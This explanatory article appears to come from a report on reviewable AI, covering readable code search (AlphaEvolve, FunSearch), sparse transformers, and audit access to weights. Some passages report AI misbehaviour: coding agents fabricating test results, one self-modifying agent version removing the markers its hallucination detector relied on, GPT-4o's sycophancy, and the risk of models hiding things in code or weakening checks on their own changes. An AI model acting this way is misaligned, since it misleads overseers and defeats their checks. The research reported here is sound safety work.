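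Other claims differ in how easy they are to test. A reviewer can check a model's claim that a certain keyword triggers bad behaviour by typing in the keyword, but a claim that a network has no trigger gives the reviewer no particular input to try. Astra's failure with the triggered adapters shows that a claim of the second kind would be weak evidence at present.

When a language model writes a network, it can also state what each neuron is for, which gives reviewers a description to compare with the weights. The counting network had no such description. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (2026) points out that people can audit written parameters one by one. This is realistic for a network with a few hundred weights and a list of their purposes.

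The stated reasons for a repair still need testing. After four of Opus 5.5's MountainCar repairs, the car rolled left before it started to climb, and Opus 5.5 called this a good opening. Kundu found that rolling left added about 11 steps on average and caused the only failure in 1,024 trials, when the car backed into a wall.

A model's confidence is not always a reliable guide to whether its answer is right. In Kundu's Atari test, confidence averaged 0.71 for right answers and 0.23 for wrong ones. But in a test with simple control tasks, Opus 5.5 was about 82% confident when it was wrong. It answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, mostly because the network had the same number of inputs and outputs as that task. Asking again doesn't help with errors like this or the 15 answers of "English", because the model repeats them. Two different models might also make the same mistake if they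 had learned from the same papers.

Better evidence comes from conditions in which a guess would fail, such as shuffled weights, reordered outputs and untrained networks. Opus 5.5 recognised all 10 of Kundu's untrained networks. Ahmed proposes giving the model one input and asking for the network's exact output, a more direct test that nobody in that study ran.

For now, the main benefit is saved labour. Kundu's ten experiments cost $83.38 in model fees, and Goworek and colleagues think that agents could take over the repetitive inspection of features that other interpretability tools produce by the million. Checking the agents' work then becomes the bottleneck. Opus 5.5 and Astra wrote most of the code for the Turing Institute's study of the two models, and no independent reviewer has gone through that code.

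## Systems that learn programs in a form people can read

Astra wrote both Python programs and neural networks for Breakout. The Python programs scored higher, and anyone who knows Python can read them. So a developer who wants a learned program that people can review could have the learning process produce source code from the start. The alternative is to train neural networks that are so heavily restricted that people can read their weights.

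### Searching for source code

Gradient descent changes numbers by small amounts, and there is no small step from `<` to `>` in a line of code. A system that learns source code therefore has to search. It proposes a changed program, runs it, scores the result and keeps the better programs as starting points for more changes. Researchers have done this for decades, but they had to write by hand the rules for changing a program, and good rules are hard to design. A language model trained on a lot of code can suggest sensible changes without such rules.

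FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in December 2023, made this approach well known. A person writes a program with one function left open, plus a scoring procedure. The system shows a language model some of the best versions so far, and the model writes a new one. The model's weights don't change during the search, so everything the system learns about the problem is in the functions it keeps.

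Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. They compare the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can change | one function of 10 to 20 lines | whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
| Time to score a program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many accelerators |
| Proposals needed | millions | thousands |
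| Goals | one score | several scores at once |

The user of AlphaEvolve marks the parts of a program that it may change and supplies a function that scores the result. The system then repeats this loop:

```
parent, others = database.pick()
prompt = parent + others + their scores
change = language_model(prompt)
child  = apply(change, parent)
score  = run_and_score(child)
database.store(child, score)
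```

The language model usually writes each change as a passage to find and its replacement, much like the changes programmers review every day. The database keeps varied programs as well as the highest-scoring ones, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that proves useful later. To save computing time, the system can run easy tests first and run hard ones only on programs that pass.

The loop selects a confusing program over a clear one if the confusing one scores even slightly higher, unless the user also scores clarity. AlphaEvolve users can do this by having a second language model grade properties such as simplicity.

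### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve's best-known practical result is a rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Each job needs some processor capacity (CPU) and some memory. If a machine runs out of one while it still has plenty of the other, the remainder is stranded, because no job can use it. The rule gives every suitable machine a score, and the highest score wins. With shorter names, it is:

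```
cpu   = job.cpu / machine.free_cpu
mem   = job.memory / machine.free_memory
score = -(cpu + mem + mem/cpu + cpu/mem)
```

Suppose a job needs 4 CPUs and 8 gigabytes of memory, and three machines have room for it:

| Free on the machine | cpu | mem | Score | Left over afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.8 | 0.25 | −4.56 | 1 CPU, 24 GB |
| 8 CPUs, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 4 CPUs, 8 GB |
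| 40 CPUs, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 | 36 CPUs, 72 GB |

The two ratios add up to 2 when the job would take the same share of both resources, and to more than 2 otherwise. That is why the first machine has the worst score: the job would leave it with 24 gigabytes of memory but hardly any CPU. The other two terms give better scores to machines with a lot of free space, which a reader might not expect from a rule for packing jobs efficiently.

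A reader can also find a possible bug without running anything. A job that requested no memory would make the last term divide by zero, so a reviewer would check that no such job reaches the rule. This is review in the strict sense used earlier, and it takes a few minutes.

Google tested the rule in a simulator on past workloads, then on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then deployed it everywhere. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources that would otherwise be stranded. The rule had been in production for over a year when Google DeepMind published its public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

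Google had considered deep reinforcement learning for this task, which would have produced a neural network. Novikov and colleagues write that they chose AlphaEvolve because its code performed better and also offered "interpretability, debuggability, predictability, and ease of deployment". Google therefore apparently gave up no performance to get readable code, but the paper doesn't give the network's results, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the difference was. A mistake in the code could also do only limited harm, since the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job.

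Other AlphaEvolve results had more thorough checks. AlphaEvolve sped up a piece of compiler-generated code for attention by 32%, although that code was in a format meant for debugging, not for people to edit. The system compared every proposed change with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs, which was possible because a correct answer was exactly defined. Mathematical results can be even easier to check. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while applying Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. Anyone can verify the 48 products with algebra, without reading the program that found them.

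Google has since made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers. They supply a starting algorithm and a goal, and get back what Beyer (2026), a Google product manager, calls "human-readable, optimized code". Stating the goal can be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and found that they spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions. The scoring function is a short piece of code that people write themselves, so reviewers should probably read it first.

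### Short rules that experts could not explain

FunSearch's inventors said that its programs tend to be interpretable. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, tested this claim on the rules FunSearch found for bin packing. They work on scheduling, so they had the background to understand the results. In bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and the rule must put each into a bin of fixed capacity while using as few bins as possible.

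They could explain one rule, called c12. FunSearch developed it for items of size 20 to 100 and bins that hold 150. The rule looks only at the gap that would remain in a bin after adding the item, and picks the bin with the highest priority:

| Gap left in the bin | Priority |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 21 | 0.9 to 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

An empty bin is always available and leaves a gap of at least 50, which has priority 0.99. So the rule never leaves a gap of 8 to 21, and the ten lines of code that distinguish those gaps have no effect. If an item of size 60 could go into a bin with 70 free or one with 90 free, the standard method, Best Fit, would choose the fuller bin and leave a gap of 10. Since no item is smaller than 20, that space would be lost. The c12 rule chooses the other bin and leaves 30, which a later item might fill. It used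 about 2% fewer bins than Best Fit on sequences of 500 items, but did worse on sequences shorter than 90 items, where too few items arrive to fill the gaps.

The other rule, c14, is only a few lines long but much harder to understand. It computes a value for each bin from the item's size s, the bin's free space b and the capacity c:

```
f = (b - c)^2/s + b^2/s^2 + b^2/s^3
```

It makes this value negative unless the item fits exactly, then subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score. This last step is odd, as an example shows. Suppose an item of size 20 arrives and three bins with a capacity of 100 have 30, 60 and 90 free. Their scores before the subtraction are about −247, −89 and −26.

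| Order of the bins | Scores after the subtraction | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 60, 90 | −247, 158, 63 | the bin with 60 free |
| 60, 30, 90 | −89, −158, 221 | the bin with 90 free |

c14 chooses differently when the same bins are listed in a different order, though the order is irrelevant to the problem. Herrmann and Pallez found they could get no further by reading the code, so they compared c14's choices with those of a known method, item by item. They concluded that c14 usually avoids leaving gaps smaller than about 20, a number that appears nowhere in the code. They write that they would have needed the same experiments for a complete black box. Their description still differs noticeably from what c14 does.

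They then wrote their own rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b. It puts an item where it leaves a gap of at most a or, if that isn't possible, a gap of at least b. With a = 5 and b = 24, this used 0.71% fewer bins than c12, and with other values a similar rule slightly outperformed c14. Tuning took minutes on a laptop. Herrmann and Pallez admit that it may have helped to know from the machine search that something better than Best Fit existed, but a person still had to write the version that others can understand.

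Newer systems may produce clearer code. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) uses language model agents that run their own experiments between changes. In one search on the same kind of items and bins as c12's, the agent wrote a program with a comment explaining its method. U(L) is the waste to expect from a bin with L units free, and the rule picks the bin where adding the item reduces this waste the most:

```
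score = U(free) - U(free - item)
```

As a made-up example, suppose that U(70) is 6, U(90) is 5 and U(30) is 4. U(10) must be 10, because nothing fits into a gap of 10. An item of size 60 would raise the expected waste by 4 in the bin with 70 free and lower it by 1 in the bin with 90 free, so the program puts it in the second. The comment also explains why c12's rule about gaps works. A reviewer would still have to check that the code does what the comment describes and that the values of U, which the agent estimated by simulation, are about right. But the reviewer can compare this code with a stated intention, which c14 lacks.

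### An agent that rewrites its own code

The same kind of search can improve an AI system's own software. A coding agent consists of a language model and ordinary code around it that supplies the prompts, the tools for opening and changing files, and the order of steps. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that edits its own surrounding code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for a coding agent, so Zhang and colleagues use tests instead.

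The search starts with one simple agent. At each step, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system first tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks to check that it can still edit code, then tests promising agents on more tasks. Every version that works goes into the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

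After 80 steps, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes are easy to understand. For example, the agent learned to view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best.

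The recorded changes also helped the researchers catch cheating. Coding agents sometimes claimed to have run tests they hadn't and invented the results. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to reduce these false reports, which they detected using special markers in the agent's logs. One version scored well by removing the markers, which kept the detector from finding false reports. The researchers could trace this to a specific change in the code, which they could not have done if a network had learned the same trick through training.

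But the language model inside the agent stayed the same throughout the search, and its weights are as unreadable as any other model's. The best agent solved 33.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with OpenAI's o3-mini and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The code around the model was the same both times, so a reviewer could not have predicted the 26.5-point difference from reading all of it.

Later systems can change more of the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that chooses and archives agents, and the agents could not change it. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer systems such as Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. A reviewer of those systems would have to verify that a change had not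 weakened the checks on later changes.

### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should build models people can read rather than build unreadable ones and explain them afterward. An explanation that agreed with the model on every input would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether it is wrong in their case.

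One of Rudin's examples predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

```
if age is 18-20 and sex is male:              predict arrest
else if age is 21-23 and 2-3 prior offences:  predict arrest
else if more than 3 prior offences:           predict arrest
else:                                         predict no arrest
```

An algorithm learned this list from data, and the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used and whose formula is secret. Anyone who reads the list can see that the first line treats men and women differently, and can object to it.

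Rudin argues that this is typical for data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences, and that people wrongly assume a readable model must be less accurate. The argument is strong for courts, banks and hospitals that work from tables, but weaker for images and text, where the input is pixels or word pieces and the model has to find the meaningful variables itself.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen applied the idea to transformers in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). In their design, each attention head reads particular named variables and writes its result to a new one, so information from different heads never mixes in the residual stream. They train the network by gradient descent and then convert it automatically into a Python program. Anything these networks learn can be converted, whereas Huang and colleagues' decompiler searches an ordinary transformer for a program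 and may not find one. However, the networks are harder to train than ordinary transformers. They learned to sort short lists and recognise nested brackets, and handled some simple language tasks, but did worse as the inputs grew longer.

### Transformers with few connections

OpenAI researchers tried a looser restriction in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). They trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others, which should reduce superposition.

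To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance above a fixed standard. The circuits that remained were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary transformer with the same overall loss. When they removed only the circuit, the network performed very badly on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

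The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first to find where the string began and copies the value of the second to the current position, where it determines the closing mark. A programmer could write this as:

```
start = position of the opening quotation mark
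kind  = +1 if it is double, -1 if it is single
print the closing mark of that kind
```

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages open brackets over all the text so far instead of counting them. Suppose it treats a list as nested when open brackets make up more than 15% of the text. Two open brackets in 10 word pieces make up 20%, so the model would correctly detect the nesting. In 40 word pieces they make up 5%, so it would miss the nesting. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same mistake. People testing only the model's behaviour might have missed the problem if they had tried only short lists.

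Interpreting each of the three circuits by hand took the researchers about a day, even though they chose tasks that looked simple. The quotation-mark circuit is also connected to the rest of the network. Four of its main components have 41 connections in total, and the circuit uses only 9. Someone who edited one of them to change how the model ends strings would have to find out what the other 32 connections do.

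At a given size, making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Larger models do better at both, but Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think these models are unlikely ever to match the best systems. They also report preliminary results from training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with connections that translate between the two models' activations, so that people could study the sparse model in place of the ordinary one.

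### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit shows what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else in another. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines whether a single weight has one describable function across all the text a model was trained on.

The system sets one of a model's weights to zero and records where the model's predictions change. A language model uses those places to write a short Python function that predicts where the weight matters, such as after a verb of speaking. The system tests the function by restoring the weight only in the places the function picks out, and then only in the other places.

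Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. Restoring it only in the predicted places leaves an increase of 0.001, so the description accounts for 90% of the effect. Restoring it everywhere else leaves 0.008, so the other places account for 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight needs at least 0.75 to count as interpretable, and its description may apply to no more than half of the text, since "everywhere" would otherwise pass. The strictest version of the test repeats this on ten further samples of text:

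| Model | Nonzero weights that reliably pass |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on Python code | 15.0% |
| A 2026 sparse model, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| An ordinary model of the same design, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and about a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed. But most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable short description, even in small models built to be readable. A description of when a weight matters also doesn't show what it contributes, just as knowing when each line of a program runs isn't enough to understand the program.

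### Building advanced AI as plain code

In 2024, Segerie and Gédéon made a more ambitious proposal on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They want future AI systems to consist mostly of ordinary code, written by language models and reviewed one change at a time. Programmers already review code this way, using pull requests, which show a proposed change line by line so that others can approve or reject it. The powerful language model that writes the code would stay inside the laboratory, and developers would release only code that had passed review.

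Their best example is the chess program Stockfish, which used no deep learning before 2020. Over the versions they examined, its rating rose from 2,748 to 3,528 while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. With a rating gap that large, the stronger version would be expected to take about 99% of the points in a match. So a readable program can become far better than any person without growing too large to review. The example also shows the limits of the approach, since Stockfish's developers added a neural network in 2020.

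Segerie and Gédéon's main uncertainty is whether a modular program can match a neural network on general tasks, which they call "non-connectionism scalability". People never managed to write a program that plays Go as well as AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing network, but they argue that people write code slowly, while future models might do the equivalent of over a million years of programming. If a person could learn one new concept a minute for 20 years, and each took 10 lines of code, the code for all of them would total about 100 million lines, roughly the size of macOS.

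The researchers tested a small version of the idea by building a flower recogniser from parts. Separate networks with fewer than 1,000 parameters each detected petals, leaves and stems, and a further layer combined their answers. The recogniser was right 76% of the time on a test where guessing would give 50%, while a single ordinary network of similar size reached 92%. Replacing the petal detector with a separately trained one hardly changed the recogniser's accuracy, whereas ordinary training doesn't usually produce parts that developers can swap like this. However, the detectors were still trained networks, and the researchers had to sort the training images by hand because language models did it too unreliably.

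Segerie and Gédéon also list problems with their plan. Companies would have to agree not to release the powerful models directly, which seems unlikely while they are competing. Someone could steal the code, and readable code is as dangerous in the wrong hands as any other code. Most seriously, the model that writes the code might deliberately hide something in it. They assume for now that this won't happen. This is a large assumption, because the plan is partly meant to protect people from models they can't trust. Segerie and Gédéon describe their argument for safety as weaker than their argument for feasibility.

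Even an honest model would take a long time to read. A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour and works 1,500 hours a year would need about 330 years to read 100 million lines once. A large company could afford to pay for that once, but not after every revision. Segerie and Gédéon also want tests as thorough as those of the database program SQLite, which has 590 lines of tests for every line of code. At that ratio the model would have 59 billion lines of tests, far too many for people to read. They therefore expect language models to do much of the reviewing. The people in charge would then rely on the judgement of a model whose weights they can't read, though they could still check any passage themselves.

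Reading speed may not be the main limit either. Two specialists needed several rounds of experiments to understand c14, which is shorter than most functions in macOS. The most useful part of the plan for a reviewer may be the rule that every change must be small and have a stated purpose, because the reviewer can then reject a change like c14 for being unclear, even if it works.

### Which tasks have yielded

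Readable programs have done well at scheduling, packing, matrix multiplication, simple video games and predictions from tables of data. In each case, people already know what the inputs mean, and a computer can score the result. AlphaEvolve depends on automatic scoring, so Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need experiments by hand.

Automatic scoring isn't enough, however. A computer can easily score image recognition by counting right answers, but no search has found a short program that can recognize a truck from pixels. Astra's handwritten digit classifiers also did far worse than trained ones. In *Self-Programming Artificial Intelligence Using Code-Generating Language Models*, Sheng and Padmanabhan (2022) had a language model write and improve programs for classifying images, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 20% to 70%. But the programs only defined neural networks, with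 lines such as "add a layer with 128 channels", and the method for telling a truck from a car was still in the trained weights.

Open-ended language is harder still, because no automatic score reliably measures the quality of answers to arbitrary questions, and a program that answered them well would need an enormous store of facts and rules for using those facts. The plain-code systems that Segerie and Gédéon cite, such as IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the grammar checker LanguageTool, took years of work and each does one kind of task.

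Developers can still combine the two kinds of program. Segerie and Gédéon describe Eureka, in which a language model writes the reward function for training a robot. The reward function is short, and people can read it to see what the training encourages. The network that controls the robot comes from ordinary training, so people can't read it to see how it earns the reward.

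## Why developers and outside reviewers seldom work on the weights directly

Like the users of Eureka, companies that build chatbots shape a network mainly through its training. They change rewards, examples and instructions, and seldom edit the weights by hand, although they own the file that contains them. Most people outside these companies can't open that file.

Reviewing or editing a model's weights requires the file (or the use of a computer that holds it), permission to examine it, and an understanding of what the numbers do. People call all three "access", but someone can have one without the others. A thief who copied the file would have it without permission. An auditor might be allowed to run any analysis on a company's machines but not to take a copy away. A developer has both the file and permission, yet can't read the weights as a programmer reads source code.

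| Who | Holds the weights | May examine them | Can understand them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | yes | yes | in small part |
| User of a hosted model | no | no | has nothing to examine |
| User of an open-weight model | yes | yes, subject to any licence | in small part |
| Outside auditor | rarely | if the developer agrees | in small part |
| EU regulator | only on request | if an evaluation needs it | in small part, with expert help |

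The last column hardly varies. Even if companies and governments lifted every restriction, outsiders would have roughly the same access that developers have now, and developers still rarely repair a model by editing its weights directly.

### How developers usually repair a model

Developers usually find faults through tests or users' complaints. They then change the training examples, the rewards, a filter that checks requests and answers, or the system prompt (the instructions a model receives with every conversation). New examples and rewards take effect only after further training. In the meantime, developers can roll back to an earlier version. After any of these changes, they test the model again.

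OpenAI went through much of this cycle in public in April and May 2025, after an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

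OpenAI makes such an update by fine-tuning a base model on good answers written by people or other models, then applying reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

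A made-up example shows how a small shift can do this. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can either criticise it honestly or flatter the user. The main signal prefers criticism and the ratings prefer flattery:

| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 30% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
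| Flattery | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Training would encourage criticism in the first case and flattery in the second. It switches from one to the other when the ratings count for one-third of the total. Developers can read reward settings like these, but to predict the switch they would also have to know how the model's possible answers score.

OpenAI's tests didn't reveal the problem before launch. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

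The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours and, like the prompt change, didn't require knowing which weights had made the model sycophantic.

However, the rollback also removed whatever the update had improved. OpenAI had combined many small changes in one model, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. It had tested the changes separately, and it suspects that some that looked good individually caused the trouble together. A programmer could undo one change in the code, rebuild the program and try again. With a trained model, testing every combination of three training changes, each on or off, would take eight training runs.

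### Would a direct edit have been better?

In principle, a direct edit could have removed the sycophancy and kept the improvements. OpenAI describes no attempt at one, and a comparison of the options suggests why a developer would normally choose something else:

| Repair | Cost | Reliability | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | a little writing | partial, since the model may not follow it fully | people can read the text, then test its effect |
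| Roll back | about a day for GPT-4o | high for faults that came with the update | the old version has a record with real users |
| Retrain with new examples or rewards | another training run | fairly good for faults that tests can measure | the full set of tests |
| Edit the weights | little computation, but perhaps a long search for the right change | unproven for broad traits such as sycophancy | the full set of tests, plus a search for unexpected damage |

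The main advantage of editing weights directly is that it takes little computation. But an edited model needs at least as much testing as a retrained one, because targeted edits can damage unrelated knowledge and even safeguards.

Sycophancy is also harder to specify than a fact. ROME can replace Seattle with Paris because the developer knows the right answer in advance. Steering the model away from a "sycophancy" direction would be closer to what OpenAI needed, but someone would have to decide how much agreement to remove, since a model that disagreed with every user would be no better.

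After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its release tests, let behaviour problems block a launch, and offer some updates to volunteers first. It also planned changes to training and system prompts. These measures should catch more faults of this kind, but they depend on someone thinking of the right test or noticing a problem.

### Why companies keep the weights private

Users of a hosted model send text to the company's computers and receive text back. The company has strong commercial reasons to keep the weights there. The weights are the product of the data, research and computation that went into training, and anyone who copied them could run the model without paying for any of that. Each additional person or computer with a copy also gives thieves another target.

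Releasing weights also creates a risk of misuse. OpenAI says in the safety documentation for its open-weight models that determined attackers could fine-tune a released model to stop it refusing harmful requests, or train it directly to do harm. The company could not then add protections or revoke access. When an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI was able to move everyone back to an older version in about a day. If users had downloaded the sycophantic model, OpenAI could have published a corrected file but not replaced their copies.

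Because the company controls the weights, someone who has carefully tested a hosted model may not be able to keep using that version after the company changes it, or to compare the old and new weights.

Anyone can download an openly released model's weights and work on them without asking permission. That is why Suresh and Hariharan could edit Llama and Kundu could repair Qwen. Other researchers can then repeat the work on exactly the same model, trace its activations or fine-tune it.

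A model's weights don't include the training examples, the rewards, the developer's test results or any record of what the developer intended. Someone with only Claude's weights couldn't have traced its Russian answers to their source. Users of open-weight models may have a better reason to edit weights than developers do, because they can't correct the original data and repeat the training. An edit or further fine-tuning may be their only way to change the model itself.

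### What audits without internal access miss

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | choose inputs and examine the outputs |
| Grey-box | also see some internal information, such as the probability of each word |
| De facto white-box | run any analysis, including fine-tuning, but not copy the weights |
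| White-box | do all of this and copy the weights |
| Outside-the-box | examine code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results |

Outside-the-box access is independent of the other kinds of access. An auditor could read every document about a model without having access to its weights, or have the weights and no documents.

Casper and colleagues compare a black-box audit to judging software without reading or changing its source code. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and their tests have not reliably found hidden triggers or the unusual prompts that get around safeguards. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the fault.

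Gradients make the search for bad inputs much more efficient. If a prompt has 20 word pieces and the vocabulary has 100,000, there are about two million ways to replace one piece. An auditor who can only query the model has to try them one at a time, while an auditor with the weights can run backpropagation once to estimate which replacements would most increase the chance of a harmful answer. The estimates are rough, but the auditor can use them to choose which replacements to test first.

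Black-box auditors also can't separate a model's behavior from the effect of the filters around it. Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests, and a filter blocks 99% of the resulting answers. An auditor would see a harmful answer to one request in 1,000. An unfiltered model that complied with one request in 1,000 would look the same. But if an attacker found a way around the filter, the first model would give harmful answers 100 times as often as the second.

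Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model doesn't normally show. Interpretability tools may show why it gave an answer, and access to the training data may show where a fault came from. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should get more access when an audit requires more scrutiny, and should always disclose what access they had.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box tests should be the minimum because they provide concrete evidence about the system under audit, work for any design, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. It also argues that their results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim looks too strong now that models show signs of recognising tests. The two papers are otherwise compatible, since black-box tests can be necessary without being enough.

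Companies can also solve some of these problems without handing over the weights. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, which lets other programs send text to a model and receive its answers (METR, 2026). OpenAI also provided the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. This access should help evaluators distinguish the model's own behavior from the effects of its filters, but it doesn't let them examine activations or weights. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

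### What EU law allows

The European Union's AI Act lets a regulator demand more access. Article 92 allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to evaluate general-purpose models. Under the third paragraph, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission "may request access to the general-purpose AI model concerned", and may do so "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

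The article names source code but not weights. Casper and colleagues note that Google, while lobbying the EU over the draft law in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated. Google may have been right about code alone, since code reveals little about what a model has learned, but the argument doesn't apply to weights.

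The European Commission's more detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (20 July 2026), list "access to model weights" among the things a request may include. Evaluators may also ask to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs, and to have all the access that the company's employees have. The Commission can require the company to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did.

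Under these rules, the Commission can evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether the company complies with the law, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. The AI Office must first consult a board of member states, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that companies must comply with access requests or face fines. So the Commission can obtain both the file and permission to examine it in a particular case, but it doesn't get a standing copy of every model. It can also appoint independent experts, but they would face the same difficulties as everyone else in understanding the weights.

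### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. They also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside audits. Employee-like access doesn't necessarily include the weights, since a company doesn't have to let every employee open them.

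Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work on these terms. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reports differ on whether they can see the model architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says it is off limits, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says only that Anthropic can redact certain architecture details from what METR publishes. If NDTV is right, METR could do little even with a weights file, because the architecture determines how the numbers in it combine.

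OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, in November. Its announcement, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, says that evaluators may receive model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, so this sounds like access to the weights themselves. But the descriptions of the individual projects are narrower:

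| Evaluator and company | Access | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | internal systems, as for Anthropic's risk teams | no explicit grant |
| Apollo at OpenAI | relevant code, data and training results; queries to checkpoints | queries, with no explicit grant of the files |
| METR at OpenAI | answers from checkpoints and monitoring records of one large training run | queries, with no explicit grant of the files |
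| Transluce at OpenAI | selected models, raw reasoning and alignment tests | no explicit grant |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | "model internals", for debugging and monitoring training | at least some internal values; terms for the files unclear |

Reviewers can learn more by querying checkpoints saved during training than by testing only the finished model, though both are black-box tests. They can find when a behaviour appeared, much as a programmer searches older versions of code to find when a bug entered. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught problems like the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, because the attack arose much earlier in development.

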